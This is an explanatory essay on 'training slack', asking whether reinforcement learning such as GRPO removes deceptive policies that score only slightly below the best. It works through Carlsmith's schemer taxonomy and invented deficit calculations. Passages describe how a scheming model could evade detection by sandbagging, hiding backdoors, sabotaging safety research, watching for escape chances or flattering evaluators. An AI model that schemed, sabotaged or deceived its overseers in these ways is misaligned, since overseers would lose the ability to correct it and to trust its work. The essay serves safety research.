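# Training slack: whether reinforcement learning removes policies that score only slightly below the best

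## The question and the training process behind it

Training slack is the room that a training process leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. The idea matters most in the debate on scheming, the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Reward is the score that a model's behaviour earns in training, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. One argument against expecting schemers needs little more than that:

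1. A deceptive policy earns slightly less reward than an honest one.
2. Training removes policies that earn less reward than the best one available.
3. So training removes deceptive policies.

A policy is the rule by which a model chooses its outputs. Step 1 assumes that deception takes effort which an honest model can spend on the task, so the honest policy scores higher. The question here is whether training then removes the deceptive policy, as step 2 claims, and how far that depends on the size of the gap in score. If the honest policy scored twice as high, hardly anyone would doubt that training favours it. If the scores differ by a tenth of a percent, it is much less clear that training responds to the difference at all.

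The answer matters for estimating how likely training is to produce a scheming model. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat-better-than-human model that developers train by standard methods, provided that the model pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. He called this a gut estimate. Much of his worry comes from a counting argument: a very wide variety of long-term goals would give a model reason to score well now and seek power later, whereas the other routes to a high score require fairly specific goals. He weighs this against the strength of selection in training. If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, a hundred extra updates to the model would cancel those odds if each at least halved the number of remaining goals, and a hundred updates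 can take little compute.

The halving is an assumption, though. An update can eliminate schemer-like goals this way only if they lead to lower scores, and if the gap is a fraction of a percent, a single update may eliminate very few of them. Carlsmith himself acknowledges that the loss in performance from scheming could be too small to distinguish from the noise of training.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

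A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so changing the token probabilities changes how often the model gives that answer.

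Developers build such a model in stages, and most of its knowledge comes from pretraining. In this stage, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of existing text from the tokens before it. The error at each position is larger the lower the probability the model gave the actual next token. Stochastic gradient descent then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, but it has no particular tendency yet to answer questions well or to finish a job.

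Fine-tuning supplies that. Carlsmith assumes a sequence that is still recognisable in current practice: pretraining, then imitation learning, in which the model copies examples of good answers, then reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning there is no text to copy. The model receives a task and makes its own attempt, and a grader scores the result. One such attempt, from prompt to reward, is an episode. (Carlsmith uses the word a little more strictly, for the stretch of time over which training actually pushes the model to care about consequences. For a short programming task the two come to the same thing.)

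The grader may be a person, a computer program, or a reward model, which is a second neural network trained to predict human ratings. A reward can also combine scores from more than one grader. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a later essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, uses the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model.

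### One reinforcement-learning step

The update examined here uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO as widely used for training language models.

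For example, the current model might write eight answers to a prompt that asks for a short piece of code. The answers differ because the software draws each token at random. A test suite gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If six pass, the group's average reward is 0.75. The algorithm subtracts this average from each reward to get the answer's advantage, which is +0.25 for each pass and −0.75 for each failure. It then changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, with a stronger push when the advantage is further from zero. The process repeats with other prompts and the updated model.

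GRPO and an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, are both policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of outputs that scored above a baseline and lower that of the rest. Proximal Policy Optimization trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward and uses that estimate as its baseline. GRPO uses the average score of the group of answers instead, so it doesn't need the additional network.

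Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In the example, this would turn +0.25 and −0.75 into about +0.58 and −1.73. *Bootstrapping Exploration* uses a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits this division. Two other parts of the method limit the update, and both are described in *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open-source system for large-scale reinforcement learning. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its value when it was sampled. The KL penalty, whose strength is β, discourages the policy from moving away from the model that training started from.

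The algorithm gives each answer a single advantage value and applies it to every token in that answer, as the formulas in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) make explicit. A good line of code in a failing answer therefore becomes less probable, along with the mistake that made the answer fail. If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a limitation of GRPO and notes that it happens especially on tasks that are too easy or too hard for the model.

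The score is the only information about an answer's quality that enters the calculation. If one of the six passing answers came from a deceptive policy, its tokens would get the same +0.25 as those of the other five. Reinforcement learning can therefore act against deception only where deception lowers the score. Carlsmith makes the related point that this kind of training makes high-reward actions more likely, but that this doesn't settle what objectives, if any, the training creates inside the model.

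### The schemer and the models it competes with

Several quite different objectives could lie behind a good training record. Carlsmith sorts them by two questions: whether the model is training-gaming, that is, understands the process that is training it and deliberately aims at reward, and if so, why. One of his examples is a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins. Another is an engineer who makes widgets for a company that holds performance reviews. With these he distinguishes four kinds of model:

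- A training saint pursues the specified goal, the thing that the developers are in fact rewarding. It wants gold coins, much as an engineer might simply want to build the right widget.
- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the reward itself, and collects coins because coins bring reward. Its human counterpart is the engineer who loves a good review for its own sake.
- A misgeneralised non-training-gamer has learned a neighbouring goal, such as getting gold things in general. As long as coins are the only gold things in training, it scores as well as the saint.
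- A schemer is training-gaming in order to gain power for itself or other AIs later. It may want as many paperclips as possible over all time, and collects coins because a good record now helps it to get them.

Carlsmith compares the schemer to an engineer whose employer has connected his brain to a machine that keeps adjusting it towards better widget-making. The engineer has no interest in widgets and wants to compose music. He works as hard as he can at making widgets, hoping the machine will make few adjustments and leave his love of music alone.

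All four can do well in training, so reward alone may not distinguish them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* identifies three groups of motivations that training favours most, at least in its simplest picture of training: reward-seekers, schemers, and mixtures of narrower drives that together produce high-reward behaviour. *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up by the same author from Redwood Research, an AI-safety research organisation, keeps these three groups. The earlier essay adds that a schemer may have reason to do things that put its standing in training at risk, such as deliberately underperforming on safety research, and that to that extent training favours it less.

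The same essay raises a difficulty for step 1. Developers may want a model to follow instructions, but if ignoring an instruction sometimes earns more reward, training also pushes against obedience. An honest policy can therefore have a shortfall too, and where the grader is easy to fool, its shortfall could be larger than a deceptive policy's. Step 1 needs a reward signal good enough that honesty scores at least as well as deception. It is safer to measure every policy, including honest ones, against the best-scoring one available.

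### Measuring the gap

Carlsmith mostly discusses models with one kind of motivation, though he thinks it fairly plausible that real models will mix several. Describing such a mixture requires a second sense of "policy": one of several distinct ways of behaving that a single model can switch between. For example, a coding model might work honestly in most episodes and follow a deceptive policy in the others.

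Under this second use, training has removed a deceptive policy when the model has almost stopped following it. An ordinary reinforcement-learning run adjusts one model, although the term "selection" usually suggests that developers discard the worst of a population of models. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* therefore describes patterns within a model that gain or lose influence over its actions. Selection pressure here is the tendency of training to make higher-scoring behaviour more frequent and lower-scoring behaviour less frequent.

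Suppose a model has two policies for programming tasks. The honest policy passes 80% of tasks, while the deceptive one puts some of its effort elsewhere and passes 79%. The model gets a reward of 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure.

The reward deficit, Δ, is the gap in average reward per episode between the best available policy and a given policy. For the deceptive policy it is 0.80 − 0.79 = 0.01, or one extra failure in every hundred episodes.

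The share, p, is the fraction of episodes in which the model follows the lower-scoring, deceptive policy. If p is 0.25, the model passes 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 79% = 79.75% of tasks. In general, its average reward is 0.80 − pΔ, where Δ is the difference between the two policies' scores, so the model would gain less from losing the deceptive policy if it rarely used it. The possible gain is 0.25 percentage points at p = 0.25 and 0.01 points at p = 0.01.

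Reward noise, σ, is the standard deviation of reward across episodes that follow the same policy. When the reward is either 1 or 0, σ is the square root of the pass rate times the failure rate. This gives √(0.80 × 0.20) = 0.40 for the honest policy and about 0.41 for the deceptive one, both roughly forty times the deficit.

With a share of 0.25, the deceptive policy produces an average of two answers in the earlier group of eight. If it produces exactly two, and their results are independent, the chance that both pass is 0.79 × 0.79, or about 62%. For two answers from the honest policy, the chance is 64%.

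## What training slack means

Carlsmith (2023), in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*, contrasts low-slack training, which pushes the model relentlessly towards the maximum reward, with high-slack training, which shapes it more loosely. High-slack training may therefore produce a model that earns less reward than it could.

He compares the two regimes to two firms. One is a hyper-intense financial firm that immediately fires anyone who falls behind on profits. Its remaining employees probably think about little except profits, or whatever their supervisors take to be profits. At the other firm, employees drink martinis at lunch, follow projects only vaguely related to the business, and only need to bring in some money some of the time. Someone who has lasted five years at the intense firm is almost certainly good at making money for it, but someone who has lasted that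 long at the relaxed firm might be doing nearly anything.

The same goes for the objection that a deceptive model would get less reward than its abilities allow. Under low slack this is a strong objection, because training rarely leaves a model scoring below what it could. Under high slack the claim about reward may be true but is only weak evidence against deception. High slack leaves more kinds of model possible, including honest ones that score a little below the best, so it doesn't make deception likely.

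Carlsmith also applies the idea to models that don't deceive anyone. A model trained to help scientists might develop general curiosity, which would sometimes lead it away from the question it was supposed to answer. With little slack, this curiosity is unlikely to survive training unless the model decides to score well now so that it can pursue its curiosity later.

But he writes that he has no great way to make the notion much more precise, and that thinking in these terms may turn out to be misleading. The notion is imprecise partly because "slack" can refer to at least three things.

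### Three things the word can cover

Training slack can mean the distance between the trained model's score and the best possible score. Carlsmith seems to have this meaning in mind when he compares reward to the human pleasure system. Many people could plausibly get much more pleasure than they do, which he takes as a sign that the system leaves quite a bit of slack.

Another is the smallest removable deficit, which is the smallest gap in average reward that a given training run reliably selects against. In the earlier coding example, the deceptive policy's deficit is one percentage point. A run that reliably selects against gaps of half a percentage point will make that policy rare, but a run that only selects against gaps of two points or more may leave it in place.

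The word "slack" can also suggest that training could settle on any of several policies that earn exactly the same reward. If both coding policies passed 80%, the reward would not push training toward either one.

The argument about scheming depends on the smallest shortfall in reward that training can remove. Carlsmith raises slack because several of his arguments appeal to differences in reward that may be quite small, and the strength of those arguments depends on how sensitive training is to such differences.

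The gap between a model's score and the best possible score is a poor measure of training slack. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of hard mathematics problems because the other 60% need a technique that it never tries. It has an honest policy that solves 40% and a deceptive one that solves 39.9%. A policy-gradient method compares the answers that the model produces, and none of them use the missing technique. A long enough run could therefore make the deceptive policy very rare and still leave the model 60 percentage points short of a perfect score. Anyone who judged slack by that gap would wrongly expect the deceptive policy to survive easily.

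It is just as easy to mistake a high score for evidence that training has removed a deceptive policy. If an honest policy passes 99.95% of some easy tasks and a deceptive one passes 99.90%, the model scores at least 99.9% whichever it follows.

This is why the reward deficit compares a policy with the best available one. A policy is available if the model already follows it at least some of the time, which gives training something to compare. The pleasure analogy needs the same caution. Even people who are strongly shaped by their pleasures may fall short of the greatest possible pleasure because they have never tried what would bring it.

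Equal scores are different from slack, and calling them slack causes confusion. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They analyse a model that is a mixture of fixed policies, where training changes only how often the model follows each. In this idealised case, updates follow the exact average rewards, without noise. They prove that if training continues forever, the share of every policy below the best average reward goes to zero, however small the deficit.

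In that setting, a lower-scoring policy survives only because training stops, whereas a policy that ties for the best score can survive indefinitely. Slack therefore explains a policy's survival if more training of the same kind, on the same inputs, would eventually remove it. If the policy has no deficit on those inputs, something other than slack explains its survival.

The proof also shows that, while some lower-scoring policy remains in the mixture, training increases the ratio of a more common top-scoring policy to a rarer one, even though their rewards are equal. This favors whichever policy was more common at the start, which could as easily be the deceptive one.

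### Coins, cupcakes and wasted time

Carlsmith's example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins shows why this distinction matters. If coins are the only gold things in training, a model whose goal is to collect anything gold scores the same as one whose goal is to collect coins, so training can't separate them, however strongly it selects for the highest score.

Carlsmith calls a goal a "max reward goal target", or max-reward goal, if it correlates very closely with reward on the inputs the model actually receives in training. If a model is rewarded for getting coins, then getting coins is a max-reward goal. So is getting reward, whether the model wants it for its own sake or as a means to power. Getting gold things also qualifies if every gold object the model encounters in training is a coin. Low slack favours max-reward goals over other goals, but it doesn't favour the developers'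 intended goal over other max-reward goals. Training with low slack is therefore no more likely to remove a schemer that gives up no reward in training than to remove an honest model.

Changing the inputs can separate the goals. Carlsmith suggests placing the model where gold cupcakes are easier to reach than gold coins, and still rewarding only coins. He calls this mundane adversarial training, which means training on a wide variety of situations that developers can create and that distinguish the intended goal from similar ones. By contrast, a model that spends a long time thinking before it fetches the coins may collect fewer of them. If so, it gets less reward than it could on the existing inputs, and only slack allows it to survive training.

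Some invented numbers show how the two interact. Say that every level of a game holds ten coins and has a time limit, and that reward is the fraction of coins collected. A model that fetches coins at once gets all ten. A slower one runs out of time in every tenth level and leaves one coin behind, so its average reward is 0.99. A model that wants any gold thing gets all ten coins in ordinary levels but only six where there are cupcakes to distract it. Their reward deficits are then:

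| Policy | No cupcakes in training | Cupcakes in 1% of levels | Cupcakes in 5% of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches coins at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetches coins after a delay | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fetches any gold thing | 0 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

If the smallest removable deficit is 0.015, training removes the gold-seeker only when cupcakes appear in 5% of levels, and the slow coin-seeker survives in every column. If the threshold is lowered to 0.005, training removes the slow coin-seeker in every column, but the gold-seeker still survives when cupcakes are absent or appear in 1% of levels. Slack determines whether training removes a deficit of a given size, and that size depends on the variety of inputs.

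In an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, the choice of training questions determined which of two policies a model followed after reinforcement learning. The researchers first taught a small language model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, to imitate a mixture of the two policies, which they named Alice and Bob. The tasks were multiple-choice questions with the label A or B in front. Alice answered questions with label A and refused those with label B, while Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A questions only, the model almost always followed Alice, and its accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero. When the researchers used the same method to train on B questions instead, the model followed Bob.

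In a further experiment, the researchers built a model that behaved differently according to the year in the task. Training on 2025 tasks improved its answers for that year but left it underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks improved its answers for 2026 but not for 2027. The researchers designed the model's behaviour to differ this cleanly by year, so the results don't show how often ordinary models behave this way. They do show that training on new inputs may correct only the behaviour those inputs elicit.

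Ties of this kind may matter more than slack for some risks. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that very similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated the behaviour. Whether training removes a policy that scores lower is a separate problem.

### Policies that rarely lose reward

A tie is harder to distinguish from a small deficit when a policy loses reward very rarely. Suppose a deceptive coding policy matches the honest one except on one prompt in a million, where it always fails and the honest policy always passes. Its average reward deficit across all possible prompts is 0.000001.

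A training run that draws 100,000 prompts at random has only about a 10% chance of including such a prompt. In the other 90% of runs, the two policies are tied on every input in the run, and stronger pressure on those inputs would change nothing. If the prompt does come up, and the model's group of answers includes some from each policy, every honest answer passes and every deceptive one fails, which is the largest possible contrast. A deficit of one in a million spread evenly over all prompts never produces so clear a contrast.

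The two cases have the same average deficit but pose different problems for training. Even a strong update on the rare prompt might teach the model to behave honestly only on similar prompts.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) come close to defining slack in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, where they treat rare losses formally. Because real training has limited optimisation power, they treat any policy whose average return is within some threshold ε of the maximum as a possible result of training. (The return is the total reward in an episode, with later reward counting for less.) They then ask when a policy with the wrong goal falls within that threshold.

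In one of the paper's examples, a mouse in a maze earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that heads for the corner loses nothing when the cheese is there. Let α be the fraction of training mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. If returns run from 0 to 1, the corner-seeker can lose at most 1 in each of these mazes, so its average loss is at most α. So whenever α is no larger than ε, the theorem shows that training could produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. The paper makes no claim about how likely that is.

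Defining slack as ε has a weakness, because ε measures each policy against the best of all policies, including those the model never tries. For the model that solves 40% of mathematics problems, ε would have to be at least 0.6 to include the result that training produced, which is too wide for judging a gap of a tenth of a point. The definition works better if the maximum covers only the policies that the model already follows some of the time. Then ε corresponds to the smallest removable deficit, or at least to a version of it with a sharp cutoff.

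In the accompanying experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid-world games, varying α from 0.001% to 10% of levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Under standard training, agents in two of the games kept pursuing the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up around 10% of levels. In the third game about 1% was enough, and much longer training made the agents slightly more robust.

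In the corner game, the wrong goal survived when α was 1%, where it could lower average return by at most 0.01, the same amount as the deceptive policy's deficit in the coding example. However, these were small networks learning simple games. Heading for the corner may also be easier to learn than finding the cheese, and the experiment doesn't show whether the wrong goal survived for that reason or because training is insensitive to small losses.

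The researchers also tried methods that train more often on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. All of these methods produced the intended behaviour in the corner game when α was 1%. The most advanced, which used the exact best possible return, worked in every game at every positive α they tested, down to one level in 100,000. A loss that is negligible on average can become large if training focuses on the levels where it occurs. When α was zero, there were no distinguishing levels to focus on, and preventing the wrong goal required a version that could create them by editing existing levels.

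### A threshold that falls as training continues

Carlsmith thinks slack probably differs between stages of training, and that developers may be able to control it by training longer and on more data. A fixed threshold can't represent this variation. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold that depends on the number of episodes.

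Their result concerns an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible settings of a model's weights and updates it as episodes come in. Such a learner trades reward against complexity. It measures complexity by the local learning coefficient, λ, which is lower when more of the nearby weight settings do almost equally well. Suppose that one policy is simpler and another earns more reward. The learner prefers the simpler policy at first and switches to the better one after about n* episodes, where

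n* / log n* = δλ / δG.

Here δλ is the difference in complexity and δG is the difference in average return, which corresponds to the reward deficit. If δλ is 10, for example, the switch comes after about 9,100 episodes for a deficit of 0.01 and about 117,000 for a deficit of 0.001, so a deficit one-tenth the size takes roughly thirteen times as long to remove. For a run of n episodes, the formula gives a smallest removable deficit of about δλ × log n / n, which shrinks as n grows.

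Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that whether actual reinforcement learning follows this formula is an open problem, but they found the broad pattern in a simplified version of the cheese game. In one run, the agent first moved up or left with equal probability, later headed for the top-left region by a fixed route, and finally went straight to the cheese. It kept each lower-scoring policy for a while before switching, and each switch brought a sharp rise in reward and in estimated complexity.

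Under the formula, a deceptive policy that scores slightly lower than the honest one could survive only if it were simpler. Carlsmith thinks schemer-like goals probably are simpler, but only very slightly. A policy with a slightly lower score might also survive for reasons the formula leaves out, such as how often the model follows each policy.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* uses the term more practically, in a testable prediction about a model that begins its written reasoning with a short passage of scheming before it turns to the task. GRPO would not train the passage away, the essay predicts, even with a mild length penalty, because there is enough slack and the model explores too poorly.

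Those two causes would need separate tests. If the model sometimes leaves the passage out and earns slightly more when it does, the passage's survival is a sign of slack. If the model never leaves it out, training has no better policy to compare it with, and the passage could survive even in a run that removes very small deficits. An experiment on slack would therefore have to start with a model that sometimes includes the passage and sometimes leaves it out.

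## How much reward a deceptive policy would give up

A passage of scheming lowers a model's reward only if it makes the graded result worse or if the grader charges for the time it takes. The size of the deficit therefore depends first on how much a schemer has to think about. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of reasoning that a schemer needs and other models can skip, although the last is optional:

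- **Deciding to game training.** The model has to reason back from something it wants in the long run to the conclusion that it should score well now. This takes some prediction of what scoring well will achieve, such as whether the model's goals will survive.
- **Checking whether it is time to act.** The model has to watch for a chance to escape or take over. It must check often enough not to miss one, and carefully enough not to fall for a fake opportunity that developers have set up as a trap.
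- **Early undermining.** The model works against its developers while they still control it, for example by putting backdoors into the code it writes, spoiling safety research or deliberately underperforming. It has to do the damage and also get away with it.

Carlsmith's impression is that the people most worried about schemers expect the work that scheming requires to reduce a model's reward very little. He calls this view the "scheming is easy" story and finds it more convincing for some parts of that work than for others.

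The argument that deception takes little extra reasoning is most convincing for the decision to game training. The model only has to notice that scoring well will help it avoid modification and gain power later, which serves its own goals. It may not even need to come up with this idea itself. When Carlsmith asked GPT-4 what "deceptive alignment" meant, it gave a competent summary from memory. The model could also reach the conclusion once and store it. After that, gaming training takes little extra thought. Olli points out in *Distinguish worst-case analysis from instrumental training-gaming* that the model hardly needs to consider anything except reward in the current episode.

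The reward lost to checking for opportunities to misbehave is harder to dismiss. Carlsmith doubts that models only somewhat better than humans could readily tell a real opportunity from a trap, especially if people and their AI assistants keep auditing the model and trying to provoke it into misbehaving. He compares the model to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state, where the police constantly try to trick people into crimes and control much of what the planner reads. The model can store its decision to game training, but it may have to check for opportunities repeatedly. A schemer that spends too much thought on this will do worse at its tasks, while one that waits too long gives humans time to improve their defences, perhaps with its own help.

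A schemer that waits for an unmistakable opportunity still gives up little reward. It risks losing its chance of gaining power, but training doesn't score that. Most training tasks also offer nothing that resembles an escape route. A model solving a short algebra problem could presumably rule one out almost at once, so a schemer would need to check at length only in the few episodes that look like real opportunities.

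Carlsmith finds the easy story least plausible for early undermining. In that story, supervision will be weak enough for a model to get away with sabotage, and the model can refrain wherever it isn't. He replies that a spy in the Manhattan Project who did nothing but pretend to be loyal could behave exactly like a loyal employee, but a saboteur couldn't. Lies also have to stay consistent. An innocent person can describe the night of a murder from memory, but the murderer has to invent an account and defend it. Even so, Carlsmith accepts that deception often works between humans and can be easy when the deceiver is much more sophisticated than the deceived.

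He also argues that early undermining, to the extent that it departs from training-gaming, gives up reward by definition. A model that deliberately fails a graded task loses the reward for that task. But a model that writes a backdoor no test can detect may lose nothing except the effort of writing it. Redwood Research likewise suggests that a model may find opportunities for early undermining with little risk of getting caught or trained away.

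A schemer can avoid most of these losses of reward by behaving exactly like a reward-on-the-episode seeker until it can act openly. The argument from lost reward is therefore weaker against patient schemers than against those that sabotage early, which Carlsmith considers the scariest kind. But patient schemers do less damage while they wait, and their good work on safety research may even help humans stop them.

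### From extra thought to lost reward

Carlsmith roughly estimates the computation used by the least demanding item, the decision to game training. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can perform fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the decision takes at least ten steps, and the model can't start on the task until it has finished them, scheming uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". The share would be smaller if the model could do some of this reasoning in parallel with the task, or if it could remember its decision instead of making it again on every pass through the network.

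Losing 0.1% of computation isn't the same as losing 0.1% of reward. According to a comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, slowness seems to count against a way of thinking only if it lowers reward. Extra thought can do this in several ways.

The most direct way a deceptive policy could lose reward is through a penalty for length or time. A developer might subtract a small amount of reward for every token, or give more reward for faster answers. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) gives the example of a model that earns more reward the sooner it solves a mathematics puzzle.

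A hard limit on tokens or time, by contrast, doesn't reduce the schemer's reward on a task that it finishes within the limit. But if the extra thought pushes it past the limit, it may lose the whole reward for an answer it would otherwise have completed.

Extra thought can also make the answer worse if it uses computation that would have helped with the task. On tasks that the model solves easily, the loss could be zero. For other tasks, suppose for illustration that each doubling of thinking time raises a model's pass rate by five percentage points. Diverting 0.1% of its thinking to scheming would then lower the pass rate by about 0.007 points, a deficit of 0.00007.

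Carlsmith also considers whether a schemer might do slightly worse work even when it isn't thinking about its long-term plans. He imagines two equally intelligent people who have to stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other for money to spend on making paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the first to become the better brick-stacker, because he would develop tastes and habits suited to the work. The same might be true of AI systems, but Carlsmith considers this speculative and gives it little weight.

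If none of these applies, the deficit is zero. A model that writes fifty tokens of scheming and then gives the same correct answer, well within the length limit and with no penalty for length, earns the same reward as one that omits those tokens. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* comes close to this conclusion for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its author guesses that the disadvantage of extra reasoning doesn't matter for models of this kind, and gives a 75% probability to the prediction, described earlier, that training would leave a short scheming passage in place.

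### Calculating the deficit

For a single kind of costly act, the reward deficit is

Δ = f × L,

where f is the fraction of the policy's episodes in which the act occurs and L is the average reward it loses each time. If there are several such acts and their losses are separate, their deficits add up. The fraction f is different from the share p, which is how often the model follows the deceptive policy at all. A model could follow the policy in a quarter of its episodes and perform the costly act in only a tiny fraction of those.

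Suppose a schemer sabotages its work in one episode in 10,000 and otherwise behaves perfectly. If it would have succeeded at every task it sabotages, it loses a full reward of 1 each time, and its deficit is 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001. If it would have succeeded at only 80% of those tasks, it loses 0.8 on average, and the deficit falls to 0.00008.

Suppose another schemer never sabotages anything but writes 1% more tokens than the honest policy in every episode, and the developers subtract 0.00001 of reward per token. If the honest policy uses 5,000 tokens on average, the schemer uses 5,050. The extra 50 tokens lower its reward by 0.0005 on average, so its deficit is five times that of the schemer that occasionally commits sabotage.

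The following table adds some variations, again with invented numbers. Only the rows that mention a charge include one.

| What the deceptive policy does | How often | Average loss each time | Deficit (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeits a full reward | 1 episode in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Inserts a backdoor, which the grader catches 1% of the time and scores as a failure | 1 episode in 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
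| Runs past the token limit on a task it would have passed | 1 episode in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Writes 1% more tokens, with the length charge | Every episode | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Writes 1% more tokens, with the length charge | 1 episode in 100 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| Writes 1% more tokens, with no charge or effect on the answer | Every episode | 0 | 0 |

Each of these deficits is at most a tenth of the 0.01 in the earlier coding example, so it would take longer to remove. The deficits vary between rows mainly because of how often the loss occurs and how the developers compute reward. A general claim that deception takes effort doesn't specify either.

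There is reason to expect that some models would scheme only occasionally. Olli describes hypothetical models that game training only on certain inputs. One cares about copyright and games training only in conversations about it, because that is where training threatens its values. Another does so only when it is given documents that describe the training process, and a third only when it can reason in writing. If such a model does the thinking that lowers its reward in one episode in a hundred, it gives up on average a hundredth of the reward it would lose by doing so every time.

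This also reduces the benefit of storing the decision to game training. Storing it saves the most reasoning for a model that would otherwise repeat that reasoning in every episode, and little for a model that rarely schemes.

### Reasoning that training never uses

*Fitness-Seekers*, a Redwood Research essay, argues that some reasoning might disappear from a model even if it doesn't reduce reward. The essay is about models whose goal is to succeed in whatever process selects them, such as reward-seekers. A schemer behaves almost the same way as a reward-seeker in training, but it must also reason that it should seek reward only because this serves its long-term goal, and stop if something else would serve that goal better.

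During training, nothing else serves the model's goal better, so the model never acts on this exception. The essay suggests that the unused reasoning might therefore gradually disappear, leaving a model that seeks reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. Carlsmith similarly suggests in a footnote that if a model stores the conclusion that it should do well in training, gradient descent might keep that conclusion and discard the goal that led to it.

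Withering of this kind may or may not require a reward deficit. If the exception takes up time or makes answers worse, a model without it scores slightly higher. What looks like withering is then ordinary selection, and whether training removes the exception depends on slack, as with any other deficit.

Suppose instead that models with and without the exception score exactly the same on every training input. Reward then favours neither, so the exception can fade only through something other than reward. For example, updates that improve the model at other tasks might overwrite the unused reasoning. Many training methods also include some regularisation, which pushes the weights towards simpler or smaller settings whether or not they affect reward. The exception could therefore fade even if it never lowers reward, and even in a run with a great deal of slack.

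But without a deficit, reward also doesn't ensure that the schemer's original goal withers, or that the model ends up as a plain reward-seeker. Carlsmith mentions an objection he first heard from the researcher Katja Grace, that once a schemer is gaming training, its particular goal no longer affects its behaviour and might "float around" from one schemer-like goal to another. The model would then remain a schemer even after losing its original goal.

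The argument also requires that the reasoning be unused. If a model works out in each episode that scoring well serves its long-term goal, that reasoning motivates it to try, and removing the reasoning would lower the score unless another motive replaced it. The model also uses the reasoning to check for opportunities, even if it never finds one. The parts most likely to decay are the plans for what to do once an opportunity arrives and, if the model has stored the conclusion that it should score well, the original goal behind that conclusion.

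Even if withering happens, the remaining model may not be safe. *Fitness-Seekers* describes influence-seekers, which want influence over what the AI does in deployment and will give up reward if necessary to get it. It suggests that training could produce them from schemers that "forget" why they wanted to be selected. A footnote acknowledges that the same argument could count against influence-seekers, because their readiness to pursue influence by means other than training performance would also go unused in training.

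It is hard to tell from a model's reasoning which kind of motive the model has. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* says "we can't tell what it is" of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at the end of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning. Many people who saw o3's reasoning concluded that it was just seeking reward on the episode, and found this less concerning.

### When honesty scores lower

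An honest policy can have a deficit too, and Cotra argues that ordinary human feedback could easily produce one. In Cotra's hypothetical, a company trains a model on many kinds of tasks, and people judge much of its work. The model knows how it is being trained and understands the people who assess it. If they are wrong and the model knows better, it will predictably earn more reward by telling them what they already believe. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training such a model in the 1400s. If the model discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by concealing this, or at least by presenting it gently.

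In more ordinary cases, the model need not lie outright. It could make itself seem more hardworking or ethical than it is, or focus on what the evaluators can easily see. For instance, it might lower the daily cost of a company's supply chain while leaving it more exposed to rare but very costly shortages. Cotra calls this behaviour "playing the training game", the source of Carlsmith's term "training-gaming".

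The same formula gives the honest policy's deficit. If evaluators are wrong about one question in fifty, and on those questions an honest answer earns 0 while an answer that pleases them earns 1, the deficit is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. This is 200 times the deficit of the schemer that sabotages one episode in 10,000.

These two policies can be compared with a reward-on-the-episode seeker that pleases its evaluators and never sabotages anything. It earns the most, so its deficit is zero. Suppose the schemer also tells evaluators what they want to hear, so that occasional sabotage is its only loss. What training removes then depends on the smallest removable deficit:

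- If this threshold is 0.05, training can't reliably remove any of the three.
- If it is 0.001, training removes the honest policy but leaves the schemer.
- If it is 0.00001, training removes both, and the reward-seeker remains.

So when the grader is easy to fool, reducing slack doesn't always make the result safer. In this example, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 removes only the honest policy.

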